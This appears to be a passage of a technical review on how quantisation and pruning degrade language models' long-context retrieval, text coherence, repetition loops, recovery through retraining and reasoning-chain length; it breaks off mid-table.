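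Red Hat publishes quantised models and the software for making them, so it has an interest in the result. Its data, like those of Mekala and colleagues, show that 4-bit models lose accuracy at 128,000 tokens. The two groups disagree mostly about how to summarise the results and what to test.

Red Hat reports that the 8B model kept 99.2 per cent of its accuracy on average across three formats and six input lengths, but this average could hide a large loss for a user who needs one of the 18 combinations in particular. If the model kept 85 per cent of its accuracy with 4-bit weights at 128,000 tokens and all of it in the other 17 combinations, the average would still be 99.2 per cent.

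At 128,000 tokens, the 4-bit versions of both models probably scored between 5 and 10 points lower than the originals. Red Hat plays down this loss because the original models scored below 65 per cent at that length, which it says makes the comparison noisy. But a low score does not make a measurement noisy, and Red Hat ran nearly 200,000 evaluations, or roughly 4,000 for each score, so chance would rarely move a score by more than two or three points. The low scores are still a good reason not to use either version at that length.

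The measured loss also depends on the choice of tasks. Mekala and colleagues tested 4-bit GPTQ and FP8 versions of Llama 3.1 that Red Hat's researchers had made for an earlier paper, *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues). Red Hat's own long-input tests appear to use the same files. Yet for the 4-bit 8B model, Red Hat's figures imply an average loss of at most about 5 points over inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, compared with 21.2 points in Mekala and colleagues' study.

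If the files are the same, the weights cannot explain this difference. Red Hat averaged over all of RULER's task types, which include tracing links between facts, counting common words and answering questions, whereas Mekala and colleagues used only three retrieval tasks. One of these required copying a 32-character string, where one wrong character makes the answer wrong. Prompts and software may also have differed.

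Red Hat did not test NF4, which produced the largest losses, or any Qwen model. Its results support careful 8-bit quantisation at any of these lengths and its own 4-bit models up to 64,000 tokens. They provide little evidence about other 4-bit methods or tasks that require exact copying.

### How rounding errors depend on distance

Researchers usually explain why rounding the weights does more harm in a longer text by starting with how a model keeps track of word order. Most recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes the match between a query and a key depend on how far apart their tokens are. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position.

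Two arrows at the same position turn by the same amount, so the angle between them stays the same. If one token comes later, its arrow turns further. The attention score is

score = Σ |qᵢ| × |kᵢ| × cos( φᵢ − Δ × θᵢ ),

where |qᵢ| and |kᵢ| are the lengths of the i-th arrow in the query and the key, φᵢ is the angle between them before turning, Δ is the number of tokens between the two positions and θᵢ is the angle by which that pair turns per token. (The model then divides the score by a constant.) Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM*, give the standard choice of angles, θᵢ = 10,000^(−2i/d) radians, where d is the number of values in the query and i counts from 0. With 128 values, the fastest pair makes a full turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

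Quantisation changes the matrices that produce queries and keys. Rababah and colleagues found that these were the most distorted attention matrices at 3 bits. The changes introduce small errors into the queries and keys, and RoPE then rotates the errors along with them.

Suppose a query and a key are each a single pair of numbers, (1, 0), and each pair turns by 1 degree per token. Rounding changes the key to (1, 0.1).

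| Tokens between query and key | Exact score | Score after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 180 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 270 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The same rounding error raises, lowers or does not change a key's attention score, depending on how many tokens back the key is. Two identical keys 90 and 270 tokens back should get the same score, but after rounding the nearer one scores higher.

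This shows that the error varies with distance, not that it grows. Turning an arrow does not lengthen it, so the error in the score has an upper limit that is the same at every distance. If e_q and e_k are the errors in the query and key, the limit that Qiao and colleagues derive is

|error| ≤ |e_q| × |k| + |q| × |e_k| + |e_q| × |e_k|.

In the example, the query is exact and has length 1, and the key's error has length 0.1, so the score is off by at most 0.1. Something else must therefore make the damage worse in long texts.

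One possibility is that rounding errors do more harm in a long text because more tokens compete for attention. Attention turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the needle's score is 12 higher than every other token's, it receives 95 per cent of the attention among 8,000 tokens and 56 per cent among 128,000. A rounding error that lowers its score by 1 reduces its share by 7 points in the shorter text, to 88 per cent, and by 24 points in the longer one, to 32 per cent.

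This fits the results on RULER, where the original models also did much worse at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000. Rounding should do the most damage where the original model only just gets the answer right, as with flips on multiple-choice questions.

Mekala and colleagues offer the rotary explanation only as a possibility. The work they cite for it concerns 16-bit arithmetic in position encoding, but their original models also use 16-bit arithmetic, so that source of error alone would not make the quantised versions worse than the originals.

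The attention calculation can also introduce errors, even if the weights are unchanged. The developers of vLLM, the software that Mekala and colleagues used to run their models, found that running attention in FP8 severely reduced accuracy on a needle test at 128,000 tokens. They restored the accuracy by fixing how the software added up intermediate results. A test of quantised weights should therefore use the same attention precision for the original and quantised models.

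### Stretching the context window

The context window is the longest input that a model can handle. Llama-2-7B encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, some faster than others. It was trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, so longer texts produce angles that did not occur in training. Several methods extend the window without further training by slowing the rotation. The simplest divides every position by the same number. For example, dividing by 8 fits 32,768 positions into the original 4,096, but neighbouring tokens then differ by only an eighth of the usual angle, which makes their positions harder to tell apart. YaRN leaves the fastest pairs unchanged and slows the others.

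According to Qiao and colleagues, stretching makes quantisation errors worse because it changes the activations. The error in a query is the error in the weights multiplied by the layer's input, so if stretching makes the largest inputs larger, the same weight errors can produce larger errors in the query. When the activations are also quantised, the software usually chooses their range using short texts, so extreme values in long texts may fall outside it. The rounding grid also stays fixed while the arrows turn, so a step size may suit some angles less well than others.

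The test used Llama-2-7B with its context window extended by YaRN, and measured perplexity on mathematical texts. The window was extended by a factor of 8 for the first column and 32 for the others.

| Version | 16,384 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.44 | 4.26 | 5.39 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 2.48 | 5.46 | 8.70 |
| Round-to-nearest, 4-bit | 2.52 | 6.25 | 9.96 |

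At 16,384 tokens, AWQ's perplexity was 2 per cent higher than the original model's. At 32,768 tokens it was 28 per cent higher, though the larger gap could come from the longer text or the stronger stretching. At 131,072 tokens, with the same stretching as at 32,768, it was 62 per cent higher. *Q-ROAR* (Qiao and Huang, 2026) reports only modest losses from quantisation in a comparison without stretching.

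On short benchmarks, stretching narrowed the gap between the original and AWQ from 6.6 points to 0.2, because it lowered the original's average from 70.8 to 63.7 per cent and barely changed AWQ's. The interaction between stretching and quantisation therefore shows up in long texts but not in ordinary accuracy tests.

The Q-ROAR method sorts the pairs into eight bands by speed and searches for a scaling factor for each band that lowers perplexity on ten long documents. At 131,072 tokens, it reduced perplexity to 7.87, compared with 8.70 for AWQ, so about three-quarters of AWQ's gap to the original model remained.

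This improvement is weak evidence for the explanation. On government reports of 32,768 tokens, the 4-bit model with Q-ROAR had a perplexity of 5.83, lower than the original's 6.07. The scaling must therefore do more than offset rounding errors, and it may partly correct for the stretching. Also, in its default form, the method multiplies the query weights in a band by a factor and divides the key weights by the same factor. These changes cancel out in every attention score if only the weights are quantised and the software does not round them again. The gains probably come from the alternative form, which scales both sets of weights in the same direction and so changes how much each band contributes to the score.

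The larger study does not clearly support the idea that stretching the context window is the main problem either. Mekala and colleagues used YaRN to extend the Qwen2.5 models beyond 32,000 tokens but did not need it for Llama 3.1. If stretching were the main cause, the Qwen models should have lost more accuracy than the Llama models. Qwen2.5 7B did lose a lot with NF4, but across all tasks the 32B and 72B models lost less than the Llama models.

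### Long inputs after pruning

Wang, Wang and Li (2024) compared pruning and quantisation directly in *Evaluating Zero-Shot Long-Context LLM Compression*, a student course report from Princeton. They tested one model, a version of Llama-2-7B with a 32,000-token window, and used KL divergence to measure how far the compressed models' predictions were from the original's on Wikipedia text of different lengths.

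With magnitude pruning and Wanda, the compressed model's divergence from the original stayed about the same as the text grew longer. With quantisation to 4 bits or fewer, it increased, most obviously at 3 bits. Keeping about 2 per cent of the weight groups at 8 bits removed this increase, and would add only about 0.08 bits per weight to a 4-bit model. However, the average divergence hardly changed.

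The researchers chose the groups with the largest weights. They suggest that a model relies on these weights to connect distant parts of a text, and that pruning does little harm to this ability because it leaves them in place. When they removed only 10 per cent of the weights at random, including large ones, the divergence rose almost steadily with length, which supports this explanation. But groups with large weights also have the largest rounding errors, which may be why keeping them at 8 bits helped.

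The report also argues on theoretical grounds that errors should build up as attention combines more tokens. It treats the errors as independent and calculates that their variance grows in proportion to the number of tokens. But attention takes a weighted average, so independent errors in the values would tend to cancel out as the average covers more tokens. Errors from quantised weights are not independent, because every token passes through the same weights. They may therefore not cancel, but the report does not show that they grow. The same reasoning would also apply to pruning, where the researchers saw no such growth.

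A pruned model could lose track of distant facts with little effect on its average divergence, because most words in a Wikipedia article depend mainly on nearby text. Stable divergence therefore does not show that the model can find a fact in a long input. Jin and colleagues found that models with half or more of their weights removed could still answer questions about a short passage, but that task does not test long inputs.

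Structured pruning has done much worse in a direct test of retrieval. In *Leveraging KV Similarity for Online Structured Pruning in LLMs*, Lee, Byeon and colleagues (2025) hid a sentence at 20 positions in texts of up to 3,072 tokens and asked LLaMA-2-13B to find it. They compared the original model with two versions pruned by 20 per cent. One used FLAP, which removes whole parts of the network, chosen by how much their inputs vary over calibration text. The other used Token Filtering, the paper's own method, which keeps all the weights but skips some attention calculations for tokens that resemble earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of hidden sentences found.

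| Version | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 1,536 | 2,048 | 2,560 | 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 45 | 35 |
| Token Filtering | 70 | 70 | 65 | 55 | 30 | 10 |
| FLAP | 25 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Common benchmarks barely showed this. FLAP lowered the average score on seven tests of common sense and science only from 69.5 to 66.9 per cent. Those tests use short questions with listed answers, while the needle test requires the model to find a particular sentence and reproduce its content.

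Each percentage comes from only 20 attempts, but a fall from 20 correct answers to 5 at 512 tokens is far too large to be chance. The results at the longest lengths are less informative because the original model also did badly there. Lee and colleagues were also comparing FLAP with their own method, and if they ran FLAP incorrectly on this task, the resulting errors would look the same as damage from pruning.

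The test differs too much from RULER for their results to show whether structured pruning or 4-bit quantisation does more harm. It used an older model, and its longest text was less than half as long as the shortest in Mekala and colleagues' study. FLAP's failure at 512 tokens also suggests that the pruned model had lost a general ability to look up information, rather than struggling only with long texts.

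Which parts are removed may matter a great deal. Attention shares must add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is useful, and many heads give most of their attention to the first token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the heads that did this most. At a pruning ratio of 25 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 67.3 to 63.1 per cent, whereas pruning with a structured version of Wanda reduced it to 57.2 per cent.

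These heads kept their attention on the first token as texts grew longer, so they probably contribute little to finding distant facts. But Sok and colleagues tested pruned models only on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, which are too short to confirm this. The pruned Llama model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6, so the model had changed much more than its multiple-choice scores suggest.

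### Biographies and stories

Mekala and colleagues also tested whether quantised models write worse long answers. They first had the models write biographies of 100 people, from the famous to the very obscure. They used one language model to extract the checkable claims from each biography and another to judge whether evidence from a search engine supported them. A biography scored higher if it was more accurate and had more supported claims, and it scored zero if it had no checkable claims.

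FP8 raised the average score by 0.8 points and 8-bit GPTQ lowered it by 0.1. At 4 bits, AWQ lowered it by 1.3 points, GPTQ by 1.9 and NF4 by 2.1. Only the NF4 result was statistically significant.

Most of the drop in score came from answers in which the model declined to write a biography or wrote one without checkable claims. For Llama 3.1 70B, these made up 29 per cent of answers with the original weights, 30 per cent with FP8 and 52 per cent with NF4. The lower score therefore does not mean that the model made more false statements. Users may prefer no biography to an invented one, but they would still notice that the NF4 model answered far fewer requests.

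Scores fell most, by up to 3.7 points, for the most famous people. The original models already scored poorly on obscure people, so those scores had less room to fall. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in short questions, where compressed models generally kept a larger share of their accuracy on obscure subjects than on famous ones.

For the second writing task, the models wrote 150 short stories that had to meet 9, 23 or 39 conditions, such as a particular setting or a character who copes through sarcasm. GPT-4o checked how many conditions each story met. AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits scored 0.3 and 0.8 points higher than the original. NF4 lost 1.0 point and FP8 lost 1.8, and the losses were larger when stories had more conditions. The FP8 result is surprising, because FP8 did well on almost everything else and GPTQ at 8 bits lost only 0.3 points.

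GPT-4o also judged the stories' coherence, which fell more than their success in meeting the conditions. Averaged over the quantisation methods, the coherence score fell by 6.8 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and 2 per cent for the 32B model, and rose by 0.7 per cent for the 72B model. Llama 3.1 70B lost 4.5 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.5 per cent with FP8 but 10 per cent with the other four methods.

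Mekala and colleagues compared GPT-4o's checks of the conditions with a human reader's on a small sample. When GPT-4o judged three conditions at a time, it agreed with the reader on about 37 of 39. They acknowledge that automatic judges may miss subtle errors in a story's logic. They also kept every answer below about 650 tokens because such judges are unreliable on very long texts, so the study cannot show whether quantised models become less coherent over several pages.

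## When does a pruned model stop writing coherent text?

A model with whole layers removed can still do fairly well on multiple-choice tests after its writing has broken down. In the most detailed experiment, a 36-layer model solved little more than half as many school mathematics problems with 4 layers removed. With 9 removed, most of its answers ended in endless repetition. Retraining restores most of the multiple-choice score but only part of the ability to write out a solution. Many of the remaining failures are fluent text with mistakes, which measures of repetition miss.

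### Measures of degenerate text

The most visible fault is looping. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that keeps repeating "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place".

A common way to detect loops is to count the four-word sequences that have already occurred in the text. "Step step step step step step" contains three such sequences, and two of them repeat the first. The software often counts tokens instead of words. Self-BLEU instead measures how many short word sequences each answer shares with the model's other answers, so a high value means the model writes much the same thing whatever the prompt.

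A third measure uses an ordinary file compressor, which shrinks repetitive text more than varied text. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) divide the compressed size of an answer by its original size. They class the answer as degenerate if the ratio is below 0.30, or if one three-word sequence makes up more than half of the answer.

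These measures do not test whether a text makes sense. Lists and structured data also compress well, so 9.2 per cent of the original model's answers on an instruction-following test counted as degenerate. Random words compress badly, so they count as coherent.

### Why writing breaks before multiple choice

A model usually answers a multiple-choice question with one set of predictions from a well-formed prompt, but when it writes text, it also has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including the bad ones.

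He et al. removed eight feed-forward layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The model's average on five multiple-choice tests fell from 69.3 to 64.3 per cent, while its average on five writing tests fell from 22.3 to 0.8. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.4 per cent to zero. Removing eight attention layers, which contain far fewer weights, reduced the GSM8K score to 36.2 per cent.

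They also derived how much a single prediction changes. Before computing probabilities, a model gives every token a raw score. If pruning changes these scores by Δz, then approximately

KL(P‖Q) ≈ Var(Δz) / 2T²,

where the variance weights each token by its original probability, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random. Raising every score by 0.4 changes nothing, because the variance is zero. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, and pruning raises one score by 0.4 and lowers the other by 0.4, the divergence is about 0.08 at a temperature of 1. Uneven changes among the likeliest tokens therefore matter most, and those are the tokens a model uses when it writes.

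After eight attention layers were removed from Qwen2.5-7B, its predictions were close to the original model's for the first token but diverged widely within a few more tokens. Some of this divergence would happen without any damage, since two good answers that start with different words also continue differently. The generated text is better evidence of damage. When asked how many hair clips a girl had sold, the pruned model began "Let's denote the number of clips" and soon produced only digits and symbols.

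### Entering a loop and staying in it

Lee and colleagues gave a Llama model the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and had it write 200 more. They compared the original with two pruned versions, both retrained on a set of instructions and answers. The table shows the share of texts dominated by repetition, with sampling and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

| Version | Sampling | Greedy decoding |
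|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Parts of layers removed | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Whole layers removed | 15.4% | 63.7% |

Pruning more than doubled the repetition rate with both greedy decoding and sampling. The decoding method mattered even more, since the original model looped more often with greedy decoding than either pruned model did with sampling.

To explain loops, Lee and colleagues separate the chance of entering one from the chance of staying in it. If R is the probability that a text enters a loop, ρ the highest probability of staying in the loop for one more token, and ℓ the number of tokens the loop must last before the text counts as degenerate, then

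probability of a degenerate text ≤ R × ρ^ℓ.

Suppose that 30 per cent of texts enter a loop, and that a loop has to last 60 tokens to count. If the chance of staying in the loop, ρ, is 0.99 per token, 0.99⁶⁰ is 0.55, and at most 16 per cent of texts become degenerate. If ρ is 0.95, 0.95⁶⁰ is 0.046, and the limit falls to 1.4 per cent. A small change in ρ therefore has a large effect, whereas halving the number of texts that enter a loop would only reduce the limit from 16 per cent to 8. These limits are not strict, because the formula ignores texts that leave one loop and enter another.

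Common sampling software first discards the least likely tokens. Among those that remain, let a be the total probability of tokens that continue the loop and e the total for tokens that leave it. Then

ρ = a / (a + e).

If a is 0.90 and e is 0.05, the chance of staying in the loop is about 0.95. Under greedy decoding, e has no effect, and the model stays in the loop as long as the token that continues it is the most likely. This explains the much higher rates in the right-hand column. Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. When the researchers repeated a sentence up to ten times in the prompt, the probability of continuing the repetition rose quickly and then levelled off near its maximum.

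Lee and colleagues argue that pruning makes loops more likely to start and harder to leave. A pruned model gives some probability to tokens that the original model almost ruled out, and these can start a loop. Pruning can also turn a near-tie between several good continuations into a clear preference for one, which leaves fewer ways out of the loop.

A test on the original model supports the idea that a few tokens determine whether a text loops. The researchers found where each loop began, replaced its first two tokens with likely alternatives and let the model continue. The share of degenerate texts fell from 26.6 to 10.8 per cent with greedy decoding and from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent with sampling. The greedy result is more informative because greedy decoding would otherwise have produced the same loop again, whereas a second random sample might have avoided it even without the replacement.

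### Why repetition falls when more layers go

In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed more and more of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 2025 model, starting with the layers that changed their input least. They gave each version the same 192 prompts and measured how many answers ended in a loop and how varied the word pairs in the answers were.

| Layers removed | Typical output | Answers ending in a loop | Variety of word pairs |
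|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | A recognisable start, then a loop | Rising, 84% at 9 layers | Falling |
| About 13 to 34 | Unrelated words and symbols | Falling sharply | Rising towards that of random text |
| 35 or 36 | One token over and over | 100% | – |

With nine layers removed, one answer began with the word "Reason" and continued with "step step step step". With more layers removed, an answer was a mix of invented words, punctuation and fragments of computer code.

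To repeat a phrase, a model has to reproduce several tokens in the right order. After losing about 13 layers, the model could no longer do this, and its repetition rate fell because its text had become incoherent. A developer who looked only at that rate could prefer a model with 15 layers missing to one with 9 missing. The variety of word pairs is misleading in the same way, because random text contains many different pairs.

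The original model's probabilities could help to distinguish loops from incoherent text. Inside a loop, the original model predicted the next token almost perfectly, with an average negative log-probability of 0.00003, compared with 0.68 in ordinary text. Incoherent text should have a higher average than ordinary text, because no model can predict it well. Low divergence between the pruned and original models on the pruned model's own text therefore does not prove that the text is good, since both models may assign high probability to a loop continuing.

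The thresholds apply to one model and one order of removal. In He and colleagues' example, Qwen2.5-7B was already incoherent with eight attention layers removed. Four-bit quantisation has a much milder effect. In the tests described earlier, it only slightly lowered MT-Bench scores and the coherence of stories.

Accuracy falls well before most answers start to loop. Removing 4 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's 36 layers reduced its score from 88.1 to 49.0 per cent on GSM8K and from 75.0 to 2.7 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. When a problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was right, the pruned model scored 91.2 per cent on GSM8K but only 20.1 per cent on HumanEval. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning makes good answers less likely without erasing them. The programming result supports this much less than the mathematics result does, and the comparison is generous to the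 pruned model, which had 64 attempts when the original had one.

### Fluent text with wrong answers

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether looping was the whole problem, in which case preventing it would restore the model's accuracy. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. Removing some layers made little difference, including several early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Removing others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming, while summaries of news articles mostly kept their quality.

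Removing a layer often affected repetition and accuracy differently. Removing Qwen's layer 2 increased repetition and lowered scores, but removing some other layers in Qwen and Llama made accuracy collapse while the text remained largely fluent. Without layer 24, Mistral scored about as well as before but repeated itself much more, giving a valid answer and then rambling on.

The fluent failures included errors in basic arithmetic. In one problem, 32 chickens each laid 6 eggs a day. A pruned model set up the calculation correctly but wrote that 32 × 6 is 364 instead of 192, and carried the error into the weekly total.

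Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from writing by asking 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checking only whether the right digit was the model's most likely next token. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama greatly reduced its accuracy. With a quarter of the layers removed, accuracy averaged 29 per cent across three model families. Errors that build up over a long answer cannot explain the low accuracy, because the model had to predict only one token.

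Pruning caused a similar loss in programming. Pruned models left brackets unbalanced, or closed a square bracket with a round one, so the program could not run. These errors increased sharply when the researchers removed layer 23 from Qwen.

Salim and colleagues pruned attention heads and feed-forward columns from Llama 3 models and sorted the models' GSM8K answers into correct, wrong but coherent, and degenerate. Degenerate answers rose from 0.3 per cent before pruning to 27 per cent with half of the weights removed. At that level of pruning, they made up 30 per cent of all failures. These figures imply that about 10 per cent of answers were correct and 63 per cent were wrong but coherent.

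The researchers conclude that much of the loss is in form rather than knowledge. By their count, though, most failures were coherent wrong answers. The true share may be lower, because the compression test would also classify varied nonsense as coherent.

At 50 per cent pruning, 51 per cent of GSM8K answers were degenerate when the researchers used passages from books to choose what to prune, and 10 per cent when they used mathematics problems. On IFEval, which gives instructions that software can check, 50 to 70 per cent of answers were degenerate whichever text they used.

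Salim and colleagues also report that instruction following is the first ability to collapse. Pruning Llama 3.1 8B by 30 per cent cut its IFEval score from 74 to 41 per cent, while its knowledge scores fell more gradually. But scores for written mathematics can fall even sooner. In their main experiment, 10 per cent pruning based on books cut the GSM8K score from 72.3 to 18.7 per cent, but the IFEval score only from 76.4 to 70.2 per cent.

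### What retraining restores

Developers usually retrain a model after pruning it. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained each on a single 80-gigabyte processor. They had each original model answer about 90,000 prompts, then trained its pruned version on those answers.

The pruned Llama 3.1 8B kept 90.3 per cent of its score on seven multiple-choice tests but only 63.4 per cent on four writing tests. It kept about three-quarters of its scores for mathematics and summaries, and 63 and 39 per cent on two sets of programming tasks. With answers from the dataset instead of the original model's own, it kept 32 per cent of its writing score. The other three models kept between 46 and 53 per cent at best.

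Guessing explains part of this contrast. After subtracting the points expected from guessing, the pruned model kept roughly 80 per cent of its multiple-choice score, still more than 63 per cent.

Retraining pruned models on the same kind of problem as the test did not fully restore their scores. The researchers retrained all the weights of three pruned models on GSM8K problems. Llama rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 for the original. Qwen rose from 2.1 to 65.2, compared with 89.4, and Mistral reached only 11.3, compared with 46.1. Removing a quarter of the layers made text generation about 1.3 times as fast. Removing only two layers made it 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast and kept 85 to 90 per cent of performance.

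Zhang and colleagues compared ways of retraining Qwen3-4B-Instruct after removing nine layers. In their own method, the pruned model writes an answer and learns to match the original model's probabilities for each token, so it trains on the kind of mistakes it makes. The other methods use fixed texts. The writing score combines mathematics, programming and four tasks that another model rated from 1 to 10. Because the lowest rating is 1, even a useless model scores about 5 overall.

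| Version | Writing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Pruned | 5.7 | 45.7 |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 21.2 | 74.9 |
| Trained on the original model's answers | 28.6 | 70.8 |
| Matched to the original's probabilities on fixed text | 30.5 | 74.4 |
| Matched on its own text, one pass | 48.5 | 67.6 |
| Matched on its own text, three passes | 55.4 | 71.6 |

The methods rank in almost the reverse order on multiple choice. Training on the dataset's answers nearly restored the multiple-choice score but left the writing score at 28 per cent of the original model's. The best method for writing recovered 64.5 per cent after one pass and 73.7 per cent after three.

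One pass took 8.5 hours on eight processors. The method saves time by keeping answers short while the model still loops, because the original model's probabilities barely correct it inside a loop. Allowing answers of up to 8,192 tokens from the start took 35.9 hours and raised the score by less than two points. The prompts also had to cover the abilities the researchers wanted to restore. After retraining, the GSM8K score was 8.0 per cent without mathematics prompts and 62.7 per cent with them.

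Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers restored almost nothing, because the pruned model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. The method worked somewhat better for Shrestha and colleagues, who applied it after a first round of retraining. Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score rose from 33 to 42 per cent of its original value.

Choosing what to prune with later retraining in mind can also help. In *ReCal*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the weights of Qwen3-8B, all from the feed-forward layers. They first pruned a trial copy to find the tokens whose predictions changed most, then counted those tokens more heavily when choosing which columns to remove from the original. The retrained model scored 48.5 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 41.7 for standard pruning with the same retraining and 61.4 for the original model.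 They also replaced the usual calibration text with the original model's worked answers, which may explain some of the gain.

Even after retraining, the damage from standard pruning remained concentrated in a minority of tokens. The worst-affected fifth accounted for about 82 per cent of the divergence from the original model before retraining and 69 per cent afterwards. Many answers still ran to the length limit. With Jiang and colleagues' method, the instruction-following score fell slightly during retraining, from 20.1 to 18.3 per cent. The original model scored 23.0 per cent.

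Salim and colleagues had more success with instruction following, although their average gain across all tests was only about one percentage point. They retrained pruned models on 1.5 million tokens. One model had half its weights removed, with mathematics problems used to choose which ones. Retraining it on general instruction data raised its IFEval score from 30.9 to 40.3 per cent, still far below the original model's 76.4 per cent. A model pruned using books still scored 28.1 per cent after retraining.

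Loops are easier to remove. Lee and colleagues collected texts in which a pruned model started to loop and had the original model continue from just before that point. They then trained the pruned model to prefer the original's continuation. About 4,000 pairs of continuations were enough. This training, combined with a change to how the pruned model learned from the original's probabilities, cut degenerate texts from 7.3 to 0.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.1. But fewer loops did not always mean better text. The change to the probabilities alone reduced degenerate texts to 1.7 per cent, yet a language model judging the texts preferred the results exactly as often as those of ordinary retraining.

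Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it on about 94 billion tokens to match the original's predictions, the longest retraining in these studies. Shrestha and colleagues then retrained it on the original's own answers. It scored 23.9 per cent on GSM8K (49 per cent of the original's score) and 15.3 per cent on a set of programming tasks (34 per cent of the original's score). Pruning reduced the score on the one-token arithmetic test from 58 per cent to 13, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing a digit, and the retraining did not restore it.

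Shrestha and colleagues treat Minitron only as suggestive evidence, because it lost twice as large a share of its layers as the other models they retrained. Its developers reported stronger results after further training on mathematics, code and human preferences, but Shrestha and colleagues tested the public version, which had not received that training.

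## Why do quantised reasoning models write longer chains of thought?

Low-bit quantisation can make a reasoning model, especially a small one, write much more before it answers. This is most likely because rounding changes predictions most where the model is already unsure how to continue. At many of those points, the possible next words include "wait" and "but", which open a new line of reasoning. With 4-bit weights and a good quantisation method, the extra text is usually modest, but it can still use up part of the time that quantisation saves, and accuracy scores do not measure it.

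### Which models write more?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before its final answer. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, quantised seven such models. Six came from DeepSeek, which trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights on text written by its larger model R1, a process called distillation. Alibaba trained the seventh, QwQ-32B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The researchers tested the models on five benchmarks in mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and the harder AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench) and science (GPQA-Diamond).

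With AWQ at 4 bits, average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points in the smallest Qwen model and 0.8 points in the 32-billion-parameter one, and their answers stayed about the same length. At 3 bits, accuracy fell by 16.6 and 3.2 points respectively, and answers became longer, mostly in the smallest model.

Liu and colleagues conclude that quantisation harms models trained with reinforcement learning more than distilled ones. With 3-bit AWQ, QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME, and the distilled Qwen model of the same size lost 10. But with 3-bit GPTQ, QwQ-32B lost 0.8 points and the distilled model lost 4.2. The conclusion is weak because it rests on only one pair of models and the result depends on the quantisation method.

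In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They tested five of the same models on the same benchmarks, using AWQ, GPTQ and FlatQuant, which reshapes weights and activations before rounding both. The table shows how much the average answer length changed when they quantised only the weights.

| Model | Original, tokens | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 3-bit | AWQ, 3-bit |
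|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 11,248 | +10% | +16% | +34% | +149% |
| Qwen 7B | 8,988 | +7% | +4% | +22% | +23% |
| Llama 8B | 9,551 | −1% | +4% | +33% | +5% |
| Qwen 14B | 8,502 | −4% | −2% | −3% | +14% |
| QwQ-32B | 9,947 | +2% | +5% | +3% | +6% |

Among the 4-bit models, only the smallest showed much of the effect. The most extreme case was the 1.5-billion-weight model with 3-bit AWQ. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell from 85.6 to 47.0 per cent, and its average answer grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

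Chains of thought would get somewhat longer even if quantisation only caused more mistakes, because models tend to write more when they get the answer wrong. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, where wrong answers took 2.4 to 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as right ones. If the ratio is 2.5, a fall in accuracy from 85.6 to 47.0 per cent would by itself make the average chain of thought about 48 per cent longer. The actual increase was about 350 per cent, so mistakes alone cannot explain it. But for QwQ-32B with 3-bit AWQ, the same calculation gives an increase of 7 per cent, close to the actual increase of 6 per cent.

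### Right answers that the model abandons

Across 28 combinations of model and quantisation method, the models that lost the most accuracy generally wrote the longest answers. Lotfi and colleagues suspected that the extra reasoning was causing mistakes, so they sorted the 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on MATH-500.

They sorted the errors into four categories: logic, arithmetic, formatting and other faults, and "overthinking", in which the model reached the right answer in its reasoning but did not give it as the final answer. The researchers labelled some errors by hand, adjusted GPT-5's instructions until its labels matched theirs more than 95 per cent of the time, and then had it label the rest.

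| Version | Wrong answers out of 500 | Right answer abandoned | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 19 | 26% |
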